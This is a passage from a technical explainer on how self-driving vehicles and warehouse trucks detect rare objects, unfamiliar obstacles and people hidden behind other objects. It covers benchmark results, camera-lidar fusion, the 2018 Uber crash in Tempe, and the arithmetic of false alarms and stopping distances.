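An obvious remedy is to show the rare examples more often. Developers repeat scenes that contain them, or copy rare objects from one scene and paste them into another. But this also teaches the detector that such objects are common. By Bayes' rule,

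odds of stroller after seeing the data = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence.

If resampling makes strollers ten times as frequent relative to everything else, it also multiplies the detector's estimated odds of a stroller by ten. The detector then gives an ambiguous cluster of lidar points a 34 percent chance of being a stroller (odds of 10 to 19) when the correct figure is 5 percent (1 to 19). It finds more strollers but also reports more that aren't there.

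Some researchers therefore turn off resampling for the last part of training, so the detector can readjust to the real frequencies. When Peri and colleagues did this for the last five of 20 passes through the data, CenterPoint's mean AP rose from 4.3 to 7.4 on the rarest classes but fell from 77.1 to 73.8 on the most common. With PointPillars, another lidar detector, scores fell for both rare and common classes. The method is worth trying, but it evidently doesn't help reliably.

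### CODA, a test set of unusual objects

Li and colleagues built CODA to test camera-based detectors on objects outside the usual classes. It contains 1,500 real road scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs and strollers. The scenes come from three existing datasets, with 1,057 from ONCE (a Chinese dataset of about a million scenes), 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. Each object had to block the vehicle's potential path or be about to block it. It also had to fall outside the classes of SODA10M, another driving dataset, or be an unusual example of one of those classes.

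For KITTI and nuScenes, the group started from the existing labels for uncommon objects. ONCE was too large to search by hand, so a program went through it first:

1. It removed the ground from the lidar data and grouped the remaining points into objects. Where the line between two neighbouring points ran almost along the laser beam, it treated the jump in distance as a gap between two objects.
2. It projected each group onto the camera image and drew a box around it.
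3. It used semantic segmentation to discard boxes that mostly covered background such as buildings and vegetation.
4. It discarded every box that matched a common object found by an ordinary detector.

About a tenth of the million ONCE scenes remained. People checked these and kept roughly 1,000. They also corrected the boxes and added new ones for unusual objects the program had missed.

Li and colleagues then tested standard detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K or the Waymo dataset. The best reached a mean average recall of 12.8 percent. Average recall is usually the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds for how closely the predicted box must fit the object. It doesn't penalise false positives, so even a detector that reported many objects that weren't there could have scored well.

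This 2022 result is weak evidence of how often a car on the road would miss an unusual object. In the ONCE scenes, which make up most of CODA, step 4 removed objects that one good detector had already recognised. Other detectors probably have similar weaknesses, so they were likely to score low on the objects that remained. CODA is therefore a useful collection of hard cases but a poor sample of everything unusual on the road.

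Whether an object is "new" depends on the training set. Most of the objects in CODA are traffic equipment such as cones and barriers, which SODA10M doesn't have as classes. nuScenes does, and the best detector in Ma and colleagues' study has an AP of 82.3 for traffic cones. This supports Schmidt and colleagues' definition of corner cases, which is also relative to the training set. Developers can improve a low score on cones by adding labels, but they can't label every object that might fall off a truck.

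### Adding a camera to the lidar

Peri and colleagues made their largest gain on strollers by combining lidar with a camera. Lidar measures distance directly, so a lidar detector can locate an object accurately even if it cannot identify it. But lidar records few points on small objects. Suppose neighbouring laser beams are 1.3 degrees apart vertically. At 30 m they are almost 70 cm apart, so only one or two hit a child 1.1 m tall. A camera with a typical lens might show the same child in colour and about 45 pixels high, which is often enough to recognise a person. Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to find strollers in lidar data.

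As a result, lidar detectors find most objects, but many of the strollers they report are something else. Peri and colleagues filtered the lidar detections with a camera detector, keeping a detection only if the camera detector had reported an object within a set distance of it. This raised AP from 8.7 to 31.6 for strollers and from 0.1 to 5.3 for children.

Ma and colleagues went further. They used a stronger camera detector that only draws flat boxes on the image and doesn't have to estimate distance. Flat boxes are much cheaper to label than three-dimensional ones, so such detectors can learn from larger and more varied collections of photographs. The method projects each lidar box onto the image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it. If the two disagree about the class, it takes the name from the camera and the position from the lidar. If they agree on a class c, it combines their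 probabilities:

P(c | camera, lidar) ∝ P(c | camera) × P(c | lidar) / P(c).

P(c) stands for how common the class is, though Ma and colleagues tune it to give the best AP. Suppose one object in ten is a stroller, and the camera detector gives 60 percent for "stroller" and the lidar detector 30 percent. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.8 for "stroller" and 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.31 for "not a stroller", which normalizes to an 85 percent probability of a stroller. The combined score is higher than either detector's score because both are well above the 10 percent base rate. The formula assumes that the two sensors err independently for a given class, but distance and occlusion affect both at once, so the combined score may be overconfident for distant or occluded objects.

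The table shows AP on nuScenes for each stage of this work.

| Class | CenterPoint, plain retraining | Shared branch and broader labels | Camera filter (Peri and colleagues) | Camera-lidar fusion (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 82.4 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Adult | 81.2 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| Construction worker | 14.2 | 25.3 | 35.8 | 63.9 |
| Carts, dollies and similar | 21.7 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
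| Stroller | 0.1 | 8.7 | 31.6 | 45.4 |
| Child | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 32.1 |

Debris rose too, but only from 1.1 to 11.4. The class covers objects of very different shapes and sizes, so a detector learns less from each example.

AP for children falls both when a detector misses children and when it mistakes adults for children, so an AP of 32.1 doesn't mean that the detector finds 32 percent of them. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the figure without penalizing the detector for labeling another kind of pedestrian as a child, it rose to 44.7. It is harder to say how many children the detectors miss altogether. CenterPoint's recall for pedestrians of all kinds is 95.5 percent, but if that figure pools all pedestrians, children barely affect it. The fused detector's AP for children drops with distance, from 37.0 within 30 m to 1.5 beyond that.

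Some detectors from 2025 and 2026 still do poorly on rare classes. On the six rarest, FSHNet (2025), which uses only lidar, has a mean AP of 3.3, and DenseBEV (2026), which uses only cameras, has 4.7. *FOMO-3D* (2026) uses vision foundation models, which are large networks that other groups trained on very broad image collections. One recognises objects and another estimates distance. Ma and colleagues report that this detector reaches 27.6 on the rarest classes, just behind their own 29.2. Their result also comes partly from outside data, since adding more training images for the camera detector raised the score from 16.9 to 23.5.

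Better recognition in the images could bring much larger gains. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the correct labelled boxes, the mean on the rarest classes rose to 73.6. The lidar detector had evidently located many of these objects well enough, but the system had not classified them reliably.

The fusion method has a safety drawback. It discards every camera detection that has no matching lidar detection, because most of these are probably false positives. In some of the failures that Ma and colleagues show, it discarded correct camera detections of heavily hidden cars that the lidar detector had missed. Discarding them may be the right choice for AP, but a vehicle could instead treat an unmatched detection as a reason to slow down. The method is also slow. Its best version takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h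 travels 5 m in that time, though nobody has yet optimised the method for use on the road.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving system, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h). It had cameras, radar and lidar, and a human operator who was supposed to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data.

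| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
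| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision and tracked her until impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. A person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, which may explain why the label kept changing.

The changing labels did so much harm because the system predicted movement by combining an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the example of a bicycle in a traffic lane, which the system expected to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions. Calculating speed and direction requires at least two positions, so the system treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object after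 each change. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the system expected her to move along the road, as a car or a cyclist would, although she was walking across it.

Her earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 3 m from the edge of the median. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 6 m from that edge by the NTSB's road measurements, so she had covered 3 m in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 m per second. At that pace, 3.9 seconds later she would be about 13 m from the edge and in the SUV's lane, which ran from roughly 10 to 14 m. The SUV was still 74 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

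About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object, but Herzberg kept walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. The SUV had about 22 m left and needed at least 27 m to stop at the maximum braking Uber allowed.

Uber's system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the company had added because it worried about false alarms. After that, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the collision. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

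A shortage of training examples can explain only part of this. Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and had trained for them, and its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk, so even the correct label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough to show which way Herzberg was moving. More pictures of people pushing bicycles might have made the label more stable, but a system that kept an object's earlier positions could have coped even when the label changed.

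Uber later made that change. It also had the software consider that pedestrians anywhere might cross the road, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the collision, the newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. That version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

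## Can a vehicle notice that an object is unfamiliar?

A vehicle doesn't have to recognise an object to avoid hitting it. The one in Tempe could have braked in time for Elaine Herzberg without recognising her as a pedestrian. Some methods therefore look for anything that stands on the road. Others score how much each part of an image differs from the training set. A third group uses models trained on far more than driving scenes, which may be able to name the object.

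### Obstacles without names

Lidar measures shape directly. If a program removes the ground points and groups the rest, as Li and colleagues' program did, a pallet or a kneeling worker shows up as a cluster even if nobody has labelled such an object before. Low objects are harder to detect. When the laser beams are 1.3 degrees apart, a plank 10 cm high at 30 m can lie between two beams and return no points.

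Many robots store such measurements in an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and estimates whether something fills each one. If a laser pulse returns from 12 m away, the cells along the beam are probably free, the cell at 12 m is probably occupied and the cells behind it remain unknown. Each measurement updates the odds that a cell is occupied:

new odds = old odds × P(measurement | occupied) / P(measurement | free).

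If a cell starts at even odds of being occupied, and three returns are each four times as likely from an occupied cell as from a free one, the odds that it is occupied become 64 to 1. The vehicle can then plan a path through cells that are probably free. Some newer systems use a network to predict occupied cells from camera images. Such a network also learns from recordings, so it could still miss shapes unlike any in its training set.

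A pair of cameras can measure shape too. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, mounted two cameras 21 cm apart to look for lost cargo. A point appears in slightly different places in the two images, and this shift, the disparity, shrinks with distance:

disparity = focal length × camera spacing / distance.

Their focal length was 2,300 pixels, so a point 20 m away shifts by 24.2 pixels. Suppose the cameras are 1.2 m above the road and a box 5 cm high stands 20 m away. The top edge of the box hides a piece of road 20.9 m away, which would shift by 23.1 pixels. The method therefore has to detect a difference of about one pixel. At 50 m, the difference would be 0.4 pixels.

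For each small patch of the image, the method fits one plane that is roughly level, like a road, and one that is roughly upright, like the side of an obstacle. It reports an obstacle if

ln P(images | upright plane) − ln P(images | level plane) > ln γ,

where the threshold γ sets how much better the upright plane must explain the two images. Pinggera and colleagues detected objects as low as 5 cm at 20 m. On their test set, however, the method covered only about 40 percent of an average obstacle's pixels at a setting that gave three false positives per frame. At 20 frames per second, the highest rate they report, that would be 60 false positives a second, though many would probably come from the same few places.

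Geometric detection ignores flat patterns such as floor markings, which a perception model in one simulated factory misclassified as obstacles. But it doesn't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock or show whether an obstacle is about to move.

### Scoring how strange a pixel looks

Anomaly detection usually starts from a semantic segmentation network and scores how poorly each pixel fits the known classes. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. If the network gives a pixel on a pallet a 40 percent probability of being wall, 35 percent of being fence and less for every other class, the score is 0.6. But an overconfident network might give the same pixel a 95 percent probability of being wall, for a score of only 0.05.

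Uncertainty also has more than one cause. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, divide it as follows:

total uncertainty = uncertainty about the model + ambiguity in the data.

Uncertainty about the model should be high for unfamiliar objects. More training data can reduce it, but not the uncertainty that comes from ambiguous input, such as a blurred edge between road and sidewalk. The class probabilities of a single network don't separate these two kinds of uncertainty, so a high uncertainty score may come from an unknown object or just from an edge.

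Another approach measures distance from the training data. PixOOD, one of the leading methods, works in four steps, as described by de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*:

1. A large pretrained vision network divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each one into a list of numbers. Patches that look alike get similar numbers.
2. For each of 19 classes, training has condensed the known patches into 1,000 typical examples. The method measures the distance to the nearest example in each class.
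3. It combines this distance with an ordinary classification score, then calculates F, the share of the class's own training patches that fit the class no better than the new patch does.
4. The anomaly score is one minus the highest F of any class.

If a patch of asphalt fits "road" better than half of the road patches from training do, its score is 0.5 or less. If a patch of mattress fits "car" better than only 2 percent of the car patches do, and ranks even lower for every other class, its score is 0.98.

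Developers can also train a network on artificial anomalies, a method called outlier exposure. They cut objects out of general photo collections, paste them into street scenes and train the network to give them high anomaly scores. Shoeb and colleagues question whether such objects are still unknown after training, and under the data-based definition of a corner case they would not be.

Outlier exposure may also teach a network to look for odd textures, because pasted objects often differ from the street in texture, as Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) point out in *LARAD*. The network can then miss a traffic cone or trash bin in the lane, because both are familiar from the roadside. Mu, Chen and Xu instead moved background objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road, which gave them over 6,000 training images of familiar textures in the wrong place.

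### Lost and Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Pinggera and colleagues published their recordings as a dataset, also called Lost and Found. It has 2,104 labelled frames from 112 videos, with 37 types of obstacle, such as pallets, tyres and balls, in 13 street settings. Nine of the test objects don't appear in the training set. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) found labelling mistakes in the dataset. The dataset also counted children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Removing the affected images left 1,043 for testing.

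Chan and colleagues also built a new benchmark and kept its labels private, so that developers couldn't easily tune their methods to it. The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, in which animals, unusual vehicles and other objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes can appear anywhere in the image. The obstacle track has 327 photographs, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A car in a novel colour doesn't count as an anomaly because it is still a car. A kneeling worker wouldn't count either, because a kneeling worker is still a person, so a good score isn't evidence that a method would notice one.

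The benchmark calculates AP over pixels instead of objects. Its other main measure, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that a method falsely flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones. Lower is better. The table combines the first results from Chan and colleagues with later ones that Mu and colleagues list. The VL-Anomaly figures come from its developers' paper, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

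| Method | Anomaly track: AP | FPR95 (%) | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (baseline) | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maximized entropy (best in 2021) | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
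| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| VL-Anomaly (2026) | 95.1 | 3.5 | 91.0 | 0.6 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

Outlier exposure probably explains much of the progress. Shoeb and colleagues list results for the method RbA with and without it. On the obstacle track, outlier exposure raises AP from 87.9 to 95.1 and lowers FPR95 from 3.33 to 0.08 percent. But when they tried it themselves, RbA's segmentation of ordinary classes became 2.5 points worse.

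No method is best on every test. PixOOD does badly on the anomaly track but has the highest AP (85.1) in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison on the cleaned-up Lost and Found. A method can also do well on pixels and less well on whole obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines recall and precision over objects and runs from 0 to 100. On the obstacle track, RbA has the highest AP in their comparison but an F1 score of only 57.4, while UNO reaches 77.7.

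Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. De Martino and colleagues ran a smaller version of PixOOD on Lost and Found and measured an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8 percent. Each image has about 2.1 million pixels, of which Chan and colleagues count about 15 percent as ordinary road. With a false positive rate of 1.8 percent, the method would wrongly flag about 5,800 road pixels per image, more than three times the area of an average obstacle.

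These figures leave out everything beside the road. When de Martino and colleagues included the whole image, AP fell from 87.5 to 0.2 percent, and FPR95 rose from 1.8 to 70.5 percent. This may overstate the problem, since Chan and colleagues say that Lost and Found labels only the obstacles and the road surface. An unfamiliar object on the sidewalk would then count as a false positive even if the method correctly flagged it. Still, a vehicle evidently can't run this method on the whole image and brake for everything flagged. The method could search only the road, but another network would have to find the road first, and that network might leave out the part where the obstacle is.

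He and colleagues tried to suppress false alarms on sky and vegetation with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Their method lowers the anomaly score of regions that match the name of a known class. Its FPR95 was lower than that of Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method of the same general design, on the anomaly track (3.5 versus 14.6 percent) but higher on the obstacle track (0.6 versus 0.2 percent).

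### A separate check for fog

Fog alters the whole image without adding any new object. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use separate branches for unfamiliar objects and for global changes. For objects they take two existing segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, which don't use outlier exposure. At each pixel, the network outputs a number κ for each of K classes that represents the evidence for that class. The uncertainty is

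u = K / (κ₁ + … + κ_K).

With 19 classes, a pixel's uncertainty is 0.1 if its evidence adds up to 190 and 1 if it adds up to 19.

The global branch averages the network's internal features over the whole image and estimates how common that average is among the training images. One version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image, and another fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions. FPR95 is the share of ordinary images falsely flagged. After training on Cityscapes, the Gaussian version had an FPR95 of 0.8 percent for a dataset of Indian streets, 0.3 percent for ACDC, a collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and 64.1 percent for Cityscapes images with artificial fog. ACDC was probably easier to tell apart from Cityscapes than the artificially fogged images were because its streets and camera also differ. Averaging the pixel uncertainties from the object branch gave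 an FPR95 of about 90 percent or more on every dataset, so the separate global branch seems necessary.

Schmidt and colleagues then added artificial fog to Lost and Found. In fog of strength β, a share e^(−βd) of an object's light remains after d metres. At 50 m, this share is 78 percent for β = 0.005, 61 percent for 0.01 and 37 percent for 0.02.

| Measure | No fog | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
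|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, Prior2Former: AP | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Obstacles, Prior2Former: FPR95 (%) | 16.8 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Obstacles, U3HS: AP | 55.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Obstacles, U3HS: FPR95 (%) | 26.1 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| Fog detection: FPR95 (%) | – | 92.3 | 84.6 | 47.8 |

Prior2Former's AP rises slightly in the fog, perhaps because fog hides distracting background. But even in the thickest fog, the fog detector would have to wrongly flag almost half of the clear images to catch 95 percent of the foggy ones.

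The global branch is least able to detect the lightest fog. The group argues that missing light fog matters less because it barely affects the segmentation of ordinary classes. That seems reasonable for Prior2Former, but the lightest fog raises U3HS's FPR95 for obstacles from 26.1 to 45.4 percent.

### Models trained on far broader data

A vehicle could use a model that has already learned what mattresses look like to identify one, rather than flag it as unfamiliar. The segmentation model SAM3, for example, outlines every object that matches a short text prompt. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) ran it on nuScenes images with 13 prompts and no additional training. It found and correctly named 84 percent of the objects in range. Using lidar to turn the outlines into three-dimensional boxes gave a mean AP of 29.8, half the 59.6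 of a trained lidar detector. The detector's own score rose to 63.0 when they used SAM3 only to check its boxes, lowering the confidence of those that the camera images didn't support.

The prompts covered only the ten classes of the nuScenes benchmark, so this doesn't show how well SAM3 would find a mattress on the road. A developer can add the prompt "mattress" without labelling anything, but has to think of it first, and every extra prompt takes more computing time. The wording of a prompt also affects what SAM3 finds. The prompt "person" picked out people on billboards too, so Deniz and Koçyiğit replaced it with "pedestrian".

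Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video in text, don't need a list of objects. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on 1,709 dashcam clips from 88 categories of corner case. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference description in the cause of the event, the road users responsible and the timing. The best result was 46.5 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5 when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict with reasons. GPT-5 got 20.0 percent when the prompt asked only what was unusual. Many of the models' answers left out the hazard or described vehicles that weren't there, and models specially trained on driving had no clear advantage. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can do now.

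GPT-5 also answered "yes" for 97.8 percent of the clips when asked whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening. But every clip contained a corner case, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. The result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would raise false alarms on ordinary roads.

A sensible answer doesn't prove that a vision-language model used the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six open-source models relied heavily on language patterns and made confident driving decisions even without an image. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, 2026) describes a similar finding from another test, DriveBench.

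Recognising a hazard is also no use if the vehicle doesn't respond to it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six models that plan a path directly from camera images. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path in real recordings and compared each model's plans with and without it. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images, but the driving models usually failed to avoid them. Even in the best case, with a person standing where the vehicle would be two seconds later, 62 percent of the plans were unsafe.

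Two of the models write out their reasoning before they plan. Their reasoning often mentioned the pedestrian, but the models mostly failed to respond. People and cars are common in training data, so the models probably lacked examples of emergency braking rather than examples of the objects. Brief extra training on edited scenes taught one model, ReCogDrive, to brake hard, including for objects that weren't in those scenes.

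### One correct alarm in a hundred

Suppose one frame in 100,000 holds a strange obstacle. A detector has 99 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that it raises an alarm in one ordinary frame out of 1,000. Ten million frames then contain 100 with an obstacle, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. If p is the share of frames with an obstacle, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

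share of correct alarms = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a detector running at ten frames per second raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Even if it found every obstacle, less than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct, so better recall barely helps. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent.

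The vehicle can wait for a second frame or check another sensor. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 99% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two frames in a row, independent errors | 98% | 0.0001% | 91% |
| Two frames in a row, half of false alarms recur | 98% | 0.05% | 2% |
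| Camera and lidar, lidar confirms 95% of real obstacles and 1% of false alarms | 94% | 0.001% | 48% |

Errors in successive frames are unlikely to be independent because the frames show nearly the same scene. If a dark patch of asphalt triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A second sensor should help more because it tends to fail for different reasons. The dark patch has no height, for instance, so lidar shouldn't report it as an obstacle. But a vehicle that requires both sensors to agree will also ignore a low plank that only the camera can see.

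The 1 percent in the last row may also be optimistic. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added camera images to a lidar-based anomaly detector and reduced its FPR95 from 34.9 to 10.6 percent of the ordinary lidar points, so nearly a third of the false positives remained.

The car also keeps moving while the system waits for more frames. At 25 frames per second, two more frames take 80 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 m in that time. This delay is acceptable if the method is fast enough. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD from about 4 to 75 frames per second on a computer suited to vehicles. However, they did this with images reduced to 640 pixels across and measured accuracy on Lost and Found only at the full 2,048 pixels, so small obstacles may be harder to detect at the higher speed.

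Whether to brake for a doubtful alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. If q is the probability that the alarm is correct, and braking would prevent the collision, then braking is worthwhile when

q × harm of the collision > (1 − q) × harm of braking for nothing.

At q = 1 percent, the collision would have to be more than 99 times as harmful as the unnecessary braking to justify braking. This may well be true for a factory truck at walking pace, if the obstacle could be a person and stopping delays the truck by only a few seconds. On a highway with another vehicle close behind, a sudden stop can itself cause a crash. A car that stops on a railway crossing or just past a blind bend stays in danger until it moves again.

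A vehicle could slow down gently at the first weak alarm while it collects more evidence, instead of holding off braking for a second, as Uber's system did. If it can brake at 5 m/s², slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens its braking distance from about 19 m to 7 m.

Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how a vehicle's planning should use alarms about unknown objects. They point out that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo, presumably because the animal may run. If a vehicle can't tell which of the two it has detected, it has to leave room for the obstacle to move.

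## How does occlusion hide people from a vehicle?

An anomaly detector can flag an object unlike anything in its training set only if some signal from the object reaches a sensor. A pallet stack, a parked van or another person can weaken that signal, leaving a detector with less evidence than usual, or block it completely. If the signal from a person is completely blocked, the vehicle can only protect them by driving cautiously.

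### A head and a shoulder above the pallets

Suppose a worker 1.75 m tall and 50 cm wide stands 20 m from a lidar whose beams are 1.3 degrees apart vertically and take a measurement every 0.33 degrees horizontally. About four beams hit the worker and return about 17 points. If pallets hide all but the top 45 cm of the worker, only one beam hits, returning about four points in a row. A single row of points doesn't show an object's height, so it could also be the edge of a carton.

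A camera still records many pixels of the head and shoulders, but it loses the outline of the body and the place where the feet touch the floor. The feet matter because a detector can infer distance from where an object meets the ground. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the floor, the worker is 6 m away, and pallets hide the lowest 80 cm of the body. The lowest visible part is then 0.7 m below the camera. A line of sight through that point reaches the floor at

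6 × 1.5 / 0.7 = 12.9 m.

A detector that mistook this point for the feet would place the worker more than twice as far away as they are. Estimating distance from body size can also put the worker too far away. If the detector took the visible 95 cm for a whole person of 1.75 m, it would estimate a distance of 11 m. The two estimates roughly agree, so comparing them wouldn't expose the mistake.

People also hide each other. When one worker walks in front of another, their bounding boxes overlap in the image, and the step that removes duplicate detections may delete the box for the worker behind.

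Better training data can help a detector find partly hidden people, because a half-hidden worker still looks different from an empty aisle. The detector can learn from labelled examples that a head and shoulder above a pallet usually belong to a person whose legs are hidden behind it. If annotators draw the box around the whole body, including the hidden part, the detector can also learn to estimate where the feet are.

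If a stack covers a worker completely, the sensor data are the same whether or not anyone is there, and so is the detector's output. If one in 500 similar stacks has someone behind it, the best possible estimate of the chance that a person is there is 0.2 percent for every such stack, including the one with the worker. More recordings could make this figure more accurate, or show that stacks near a packing station hide people more often, but they can't show which stack has a person behind it today. This is why Schmidt and colleagues treat observability cases separately from corner cases.

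### A worker steps out

Suppose a truck with a sensor at the middle of its front drives past a pallet stack, and a worker is standing just beyond the far end. Let s be the sideways distance from the sensor's line of travel to the stack, w the sideways distance from that line to the worker, and b how far past the end of the stack the worker stands. The sensor first has a clear line to the worker when the distance between them, measured along the aisle, is

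d = b·w / (w − s).

If the stack is 0.8 m from the sensor's line, and the worker is 1.2 m from the line and 0.5 m past the end, d is 1.5 m. To stop, a truck with speed v, reaction delay t and braking a needs

v·t + v²/2a.

At 2.4 m/s (8.6 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 2 m/s², the truck travels 0.72 m before it brakes and 1.44 m while braking, about 2.2 m in total, so it can't stop in time. If the truck is 1.2 m wide and the worker steps out at 1.3 m/s, the average that Caesar and colleagues give for moving pedestrians in nuScenes, the truck hits the worker about 0.7 s later at 1.6 m/s. The worker is then 0.3 m from the middle of the truck's path.

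Solving for the speed at which the truck can just stop gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad),

which is about 1.9 m/s for d = 1.5 m. Harder braking would allow a higher speed, but a truck that brakes too hard may lose its load. Driving farther from the stack also helps. With another 40 cm of clearance, the sensor has a line to the worker at 2.0 m and the truck could travel at 2.3 m/s.

The calculation assumes that the truck reacts to the first visible part of the worker. If its detector needs another 25 cm of the body in view, this could add up to 0.2 s to the delay and reduce the safe speed to about 1.6 m/s. Training the detector on examples of people emerging from behind goods could shorten this extra delay, but not the time before the worker comes into view.

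### How labels and scores leave out hidden people

Annotators can't label a person who appears in none of the recordings. The nuScenes team also left out objects with no lidar or radar points, and Deniz and Koçyiğit note that the official scoring excludes them too. This is reasonable for a detection test, because a detector shouldn't be penalised for missing something the sensors didn't measure. But it means a vehicle could have a perfect detection score and still drive too fast past a blind corner.

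Developers may also remove some hidden people from the training data. Caesar and colleagues trained one camera-based detector only on objects that were at least 40 percent visible. A worker with only a head and shoulder showing would probably fall below that limit. Unless the training program ignores that part of the image, it treats the worker as background and trains the detector not to report such people. The worker can still count in the test if at least one lidar point hits them. The team trained its lidar detector on every label with at least one lidar point, so that detector had more examples of mostly hidden people to learn from.

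Each object in nuScenes has a visibility level, which records how much of it is visible in the camera images. Developers could use these levels to calculate recall separately for people in plain view and people who are mostly hidden. The main score combines both groups, so failures on a small number of hidden people barely affect it.

The nuScenes detection benchmark also limits a detector to the last half second of sensor data, so the detector can't use an earlier sighting of a person who has been behind a van for two seconds. A separate tracking test allows the full history. One of its measures is the longest gap in the detection of each object, because Caesar and colleagues consider several short gaps more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

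### How much a truck hides

Large vehicles hide people and other road users from everyone nearby, including the vehicles' own drivers or driving systems. *TruckV2X* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this in simulated traffic. The researchers built a simulated tractor with a trailer and recorded 64 scenarios with lidar and cameras on the tractor, the trailer, a nearby car and a roadside post.

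Within 120 m, the truck typically hid 10 to 30 objects from the car. It usually hid fewer than 20 from the roadside post, whose lidar was 4 m above the ground. The trailer also hid up to 10 objects from its own tractor on a straight road, and 20 to 30 in turns, when the trailer swings out of line. A turning truck may also cut across the path of a cyclist or pedestrian beside it.

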